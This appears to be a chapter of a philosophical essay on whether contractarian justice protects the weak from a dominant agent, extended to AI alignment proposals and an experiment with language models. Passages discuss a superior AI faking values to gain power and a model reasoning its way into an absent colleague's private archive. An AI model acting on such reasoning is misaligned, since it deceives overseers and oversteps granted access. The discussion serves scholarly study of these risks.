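The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf tried to justify protecting the vulnerable without appealing to humanity. In *Strategic Justice* (2019), he treats justice as a set of conventions that benefit everyone who contributes. Each person follows them because she expects that if she doesn't, others will stop restraining themselves towards her. He then asks how such people would treat someone who can't contribute and so has nothing to withhold.

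His answer is a repeated game, which Eriksson describes. In each round the players meet in random pairs, and one player in each pair, the provider, has a good to divide with the other, the recipient. An active recipient can reject the provider's offer and destroy the good, as in the ultimatum game, while an inactive recipient has to accept it, as in the dictator game. Everyone is inactive some of the time, and some people are inactive all their lives.

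Under the convention, providers must give half to any innocent recipient, active or not. A provider who gives an innocent person less than half becomes guilty. From then on, other providers give him nothing, and active recipients reject any offer he makes, however generous. If people care enough about later rounds, they do better to share, even with those who can't retaliate.

Sharing with inactive people can benefit providers because they will sometimes be inactive themselves. Vanderschraaf considers a provider who meets only inactive recipients. Even this provider gains from a rule of universal sharing if he is inactive more than 29.29 per cent of the time. Square-root utilities, like those of the cautious marsh-keeper in an earlier section, produce this figure. Half of the good is then worth about 0.71 and the whole is worth 1, so a provider loses about 0.29 by sharing and an inactive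 recipient gains about 0.71.

Eriksson objects that the able members could do better still by leaving out people who are permanently inactive. Suppose 10 people in every 100 are permanently inactive. In each round, 50 of the other 90 are providers, 20 are active recipients and 20 are temporarily inactive. With square-root utilities, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

| Whom providers share with | Average for the other 90 | Average for the permanently inactive |
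|---|---|---|
| Only active recipients | 0.65 | 0 |
| Everyone | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Everyone except the permanently inactive | 0.74 | 0 |

Vanderschraaf is right that the 90 prefer universal sharing to sharing only with active recipients, but the last rule, which excludes only the permanently inactive, is better for them than either. They can adopt it as long as they can tell who is permanently inactive, which Eriksson thinks is usually easy. The threat of punishment doesn't explain why they would choose universal sharing, because with suitable punishments they could enforce almost any rule, including one against sharing with the permanently inactive.

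Vanderschraaf could say that he only meant to show that universal sharing is possible. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, separates three complaints: that such a theory can't protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. Vanderschraaf answers the first with his game. On the second, Van Schoelandt concedes that nobody can guarantee protection, and says that defenders must argue that a theory of justice shouldn't have to provide a guarantee. He leaves the third to further research.

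Eriksson also thinks Vanderschraaf relies on a moral assumption when he requires contributions only from people who can make them. Vanderschraaf had accused Gauthier of something similar, because Gauthier's parties respect property rights before they have agreed on any.

### When nobody can punish the provider

The game has a different result if the marsh-keeper joins it as a dominant agent. She is always a provider and never needs anyone else's goods, and nobody can destroy hers. She gets 0.71 in each round if she shares and 1 if she doesn't. The others can declare her guilty, but they have nothing to withhold from her and would gain nothing by rejecting her offers. An ordinary provider who kept everything would gain 0.29 once and then suffer for it in later rounds. The marsh-keeper would gain 0.29 every round, so no amount of patience would give her a reason to share.

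Vanderschraaf's definition of a system of justice requires each party to expect to do worse by breaking the rules. An agent who gains nothing from the rules doesn't expect this, so no such system can include her. People who were active recipients among themselves are inactive in relation to her. They could refuse to deal with anyone who helped her, but she needs no help.

Some writers have tried to widen the idea of a contribution so that everyone can make one, for example by obeying the law and leaving others in peace. Eriksson replies, as Vanderschraaf does, that nobody would give anything up in exchange for the restraint of a person who couldn't do much damage anyway. For the same reason, a dominant agent gains nothing from the restraint of everyone else in the valley.

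Sugden offers a more realistic account of how the vulnerable come to be protected. In some working-class communities in Britain before the welfare state, workers took up collections for colleagues who were sick or injured. Anyone who didn't contribute lost his own claim to help. Sugden doesn't think two self-interested people would ever make such an agreement if one could never help the other. But once able people have such a scheme, only a small change is needed to get from "everyone who is healthy should contribute" to "everyone who is healthy should contribute if they can". Habit or sympathy could lead them to make that change, and the usual penalties would then keep people following the wider rule.

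A marsh-keeper who grew up with such a scheme might keep to it out of habit after she became dominant. But the habit would no longer serve her goals, and if she reconsidered it, the scheme would give her no reason to continue.

### An agreement that nobody made

The lexicographer might appeal to the bargain they would have struck before she built her walls. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that such a bargain could give her a reason to do anything. He grants, for the sake of argument, that it can be rational to keep an agreement people have actually made, but Gauthier asks people to keep an agreement they *would* have made in a situation they were never in.

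Carlsmith imagines an eccentric who offers someone ten million dollars to press a button that will leave her disposed, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of her hair whenever anyone shouts "Eureka!" It is rational to press it. But if she refuses and then hears her roommate shout the word, she has no reason to tear out her hair. Neither does someone who never met the eccentric but would have pressed the button if she had. For almost any commitment, we can imagine a situation in which making it would be beneficial, so a defender of hypothetical agreement has to explain why one of these situations matters and the rest don't.

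In 2013 Gauthier answered an objection of this kind by saying that people can't hold the bargaining session, but that by keeping to the terms they would have reached, they bring society as close as possible to a voluntary association. Many people would find that attractive, but the marsh-keeper need not, and if she doesn't, Gauthier has no further argument that appeals to her own goals. She can also answer the lexicographer's imaginary bargain, set before the walls went up, by proposing one set afterwards. He then needs a reason to prefer his date, and fairness gives her such a reason only if she already cares about it.

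### The wrong kind of reason

Carlsmith also objects to Gauthier's argument even where it succeeds. Suppose an egoist beats up a homeless man for fun and gets away with it. Gauthier wants to say that the egoist made a mistake, but on his account the mistake is that a disposition to do such things would have deprived the egoist of some of the benefits of cooperation. Carlsmith compares this to saving too little for retirement. On this account, the victim's pain matters only because the victim would have bargained to avoid it, whereas most people would say that the pain made the attack wrong.

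He illustrates the point with a machine that has no consciousness and "prefers" that nobody bring gummy bears into a certain patch of desert. If the machine had enough to offer in return, Gauthier's agents would have the same kind of reason to keep gummy bears out of that patch as to leave the homeless man alone.

Carlsmith no longer thinks this objection is decisive. Anyone trying to persuade a paperclip collector to treat people well will have to mention paperclips at some point, since the collector cares about nothing else. People who care about the homeless man can still help him for his own sake, and Gauthier never said otherwise. So the objection is mainly a reason not to call the resulting rules the whole of morality.

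Carlsmith finds the position of the weak more troubling. Suppose two men, Big and Little, can each give himself one happy day or give the other man two. If each gives, both have two. But Big can also get three happy days by burning Little alive. If Big is an egoist, Gauthier's theory gives him no reason not to burn Little. If Little could offer only 1.1 happy days, Big would burn him for 1.2. A person's protection also depends on their ability to see through liars, because Gauthier's agents keep their word only when others could tell that they were planning to break it. Carlsmith asks whether owning a lie detector would then raise a person's moral status.

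He therefore treats Gauthier's subject as cooperation, which he keeps separate from morality. He also worries that people who hope to derive decency from game theory will expect powerful AI systems to become considerate once they are clever enough. Such systems might stand to us as Big stands to Little.

### Reasoning together

Carlsmith refers readers to Nicholas Southwood for a fuller account of what self-interested reasons lack. In *Contractualism and the Foundations of Morality* (2010), Southwood argues that theories descended from Hobbes ground morality in the wrong sort of consideration, while theories descended from Kant assume moral ideas that a contract was supposed to explain. He proposes a third kind, deliberative contractualism. On this view, morality is the common code that people would agree to live by if they were perfectly rational in deliberating with one another. The standards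 for this rationality concern how people reason together about what to do, not how well each person serves his or her own goals. Southwood intends these standards to have no moral content of their own.

If Southwood is right, the marsh-keeper can do wrong even when she gains by it, because her walls don't improve her arguments. But she can ask why she should reason with a neighbour whose agreement she doesn't need. Even if she is excellent at working out how to get more herons, Southwood would have to show that she is failing at something else she has reason to do well. Gewirth had the same difficulty when he tried to show that an agent contradicts itself if it ignores other people's needs. Southwood lets the parties have any goals, but he rejects the claim that rationality consists only in serving those goals, which is the part of the contractarian premise that a dominant agent could be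 expected to accept.

### Learning to value the other party

Another response is to let self-interest and bargaining settle the terms but look elsewhere for the motive to keep them. Gauthier partly does this in a chapter of *Morals by Agreement* on what he calls the liberal individual. He suggests that people who gain from fair cooperation naturally come to care about those they cooperate with, especially when they do something together that none could do alone, such as playing in an orchestra. They first check that the arrangement benefits them and then grow attached to it. Carlsmith adds that agents who spend a lot of time working out what others want might find it simpler to give those wants some weight directly.

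Suppose the payoffs in the neighbours' table are cartloads of timber, and the marsh-keeper can now raid safely. Raiding gets her 5 and leaves the lexicographer with nothing, while peace gets them 3 each. She prefers peace if she cares about each of his cartloads more than two-thirds as much as each of her own. That is a lot of concern to expect from a business partner, though perhaps not from a friend.

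If she reached that point while they were still equals, her concern could outlast the equality. It could even solve the problem of promises from a party that is growing stronger, if the lexicographer could tell that her concern was real. But if she wanted only herons, she would have mixed feelings about letting herself come to care. Caring might win her a neighbour's trust while she was weak, but it would make her lose two cartloads a season once she was strong, so she would do best to appear to care without actually caring.

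Gauthier can begin with agents who have any goals, but his suggestion also requires those goals to change as the agents cooperate. This often happens with people, who grow fond of those they work with, but it might not happen with a paperclip collector. Even among people, this affection starts with useful partners, so it might never reach someone like Little, who has nothing to offer.

### Conditions on becoming strong

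In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard observes that the existing social contract assumes that people have roughly equal intelligence, share some values by nature and live for similar lengths of time. He expects new technology to end all three. The main clause of his new contract is that a mind may be more intelligent than a human only if it values the long-term life satisfaction of all intelligent minds. He would set this condition before anyone becomes dominant.

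He adds that when such a mind counts satisfaction, it should give unhappiness more weight than happiness and treat dead people as maximally unhappy. Without the second rule, it might kill unhappy people to reduce unhappiness. He also says it should increase its computing resources only when this produces a net benefit.

Hibbard's condition addresses the case that defeats the other theories, because a mind that met it would want to leave the lexicographer alone. But the strong mind isn't a party to this contract, which is made between people who are still roughly equal. They agree on what they will allow anyone to build or become, and enforce the agreement through what Hibbard calls "collective, democratic control over technology". They can refuse greater intelligence to an applicant whose values they dislike, but they can't easily take it back once they have granted it. They would therefore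 have to judge those values correctly beforehand, when the applicant would have a strong incentive to fake them.

A contractarian could accept this as an agreement among people who each fear someone else's superintelligence. They might all sign it to protect what they care about, whether that is herons or dictionaries. The claim that any goal will do then holds only for those who remain at human level, and Hibbard excludes most possible goals for anything more capable.

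### Artificial allies

The philosopher Peter Railton would include artificial agents in the social contract. According to Kiener's *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, Railton was mainly concerned with today's partially intelligent systems, such as those that drive cars or help with medical diagnosis, and not superintelligence. Railton suggested that people should regard such a system as an "ally", less than a person but more than a tool, because it is capable of the kind of rationality that cooperation requires. A social contract could then govern dealings between people and AI systems, and among the systems themselves.

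The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected from the audience that an interest is something whose satisfaction improves a being's well-being, and that AI systems have no well-being. Railton conceded that artificial interests are different but said they are real, since events can advance or set back the objectives in a system's value function. Contractarians should side with Railton, because an agent can have utilities in their sense without feeling anything.

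Kiener raises further doubts about trust and accountability. A friend who promises to help with a move and doesn't turn up betrays a trust, but a computer that breaks down only disappoints someone who relied on it. Railton accepts that AI systems are not yet morally accountable to anyone. This matters less to a contractarian than to Kiener, because a party that is incapable of betrayal can still have reason to keep an agreement if others can make it worse off for breaking it.

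That last condition is true of a driving system that its owner can switch off. Railton's proposal is therefore strongest where people still have more power than the system, and he didn't offer it as a way to restrain a dominant agent. A system with any objective can be an ally in his sense, but he doesn't rely on the contract alone to make it a good one. He also wants artificial systems to learn to respond to the morally relevant features of a situation, much as children do.

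### Training an agent to follow agreed terms

Developers may be able to choose an AI system's motives, in which case they don't need to persuade it to follow the rules. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that developers train each AI system to follow standards that the people it affects have negotiated for its role. They call this contractualist alignment, using "contractualist" broadly enough to include contractarian theories. Alignment here means getting an AI system to act as people intend or as some accepted standard requires.

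They contrast their proposal with training one powerful system to satisfy the combined preferences of humanity. That would require a common scale for everyone's preferences, which may not exist, and a developer willing to build a system that favoured nobody. The developer might well impose its own values instead. Negotiated standards require less of people, because self-interested developers and users can all gain from them, and people who disagree about what is best can still agree that driving systems should follow the rules of the road.

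Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think mutual benefit is always enough. They favour a more demanding test, under which developers must justify an AI system's goals to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. In one of their examples, copyright holders can veto the use of their work even if most users would enjoy the result. They suggest working out what people would have agreed to when those people can't negotiate. Carlsmith's objection to hypothetical agreements has less force here, because developers use the imaginary agreement to choose what to train and don't claim that it gives the AI system a reason to comply.

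In this proposal, people negotiate the contract with one another, and it sets the standards for the AI system. The claim that any goal will do still applies to the people, who can have very different goals, but not to the system, which has to want to follow the standards. The problem of dominance also returns among the people, because a company or government that controlled the strongest systems and needed nobody's cooperation would have no self-interested reason to negotiate the standards for those systems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope for a world of many developers and many AI systems, in which no one is in that position.

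### Simulated bargains

Actual negotiations are slow, and an AI agent often has to decide in seconds. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such agents estimate what the affected parties would agree to, with only as much effort as the case deserves. One of the paper's definitions of the ideal agreement is the Nash solution. An agent can approximate it with little effort by following an established rule, or with more effort by simulating a negotiation. It should choose the method whose expected benefit most exceeds the effort required.

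They tested the idea on the language models DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini. They first developed their prompts on 130 stories in which a stranger offers a man money to do something to his absent neighbour's property, ranging from easy cases, such as pouring concrete down the neighbour's drains for ten cents, to hard ones, such as replacing one flower with a plastic one for a million dollars. The main test used 240 stories about AI agents, half of them easy and half hard. In one hard story, a research assistant can secure a million-dollar grant only by reading one file in an unreachable colleague's restricted folder.

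The researchers decided the correct answers themselves. The agent was supposed to follow the rule in every easy case and break it in every hard case, because the researchers judged that breaking it there would benefit everyone and that the absent person would consent.

| Instruction to the model | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases | Length of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | Nearly perfect | Noticeably lower | Shortest |
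| Apply the obvious rules | Nearly perfect | Low | Short |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Longest |
| Choose between rules and negotiation | Nearly perfect | Between the two | Between the two |

The smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most from the option to choose a method. The models evidently distinguished many of the unusual cases from the ordinary ones and used less effort on the ordinary ones.

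These results are weak evidence of whether the models would make good decisions on other people's behalf. The negotiation prompt included instructions to maximize mutual benefit and set aside other moral ideas. Mutual benefit was also the standard for correct answers, so a model that followed the prompt would score well. The experiment included no hard cases in which a large benefit tempted the agent to break a rule it should have kept. The models also had no stake in the outcome, so the experiment didn't test whether they would accept terms that required them to give something up.

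Consent is also hard to establish when the person affected is absent. In one hard case, DeepSeek R1 had to decide whether to search an absent team member's private archive for an email that would save a project. It reasoned that the team member, Chloe, would probably agree, since she would share in the bonus and keep her job. That may be true, but Chloe might have cared more about her privacy than the model supposed. Among equals, someone in her position can complain afterwards and get the practice changed, but if the agent is much stronger than she is, only its guess about her wishes protects her.

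Even a perfect simulation might not protect her. Levine and colleagues measure each party's gain from what it would have without cooperation, and a dominant agent would already have nearly everything. In the earlier example, the marsh-keeper was 95 per cent sure of winning a war in which she would lose very little, and the Nash solution gave her the whole valley. An AI agent in her place that sincerely tried to follow the Nash solution, measuring gains from the likely result of a war, would take the valley too. Levine and colleagues avoid this by counting only agreements free from deception, manipulation and coercion. That condition resembles Gauthier's proviso, and a dominant agent would have no reason of its own to accept it, so its developers would have to train it to respect the condition as well as the bargain.
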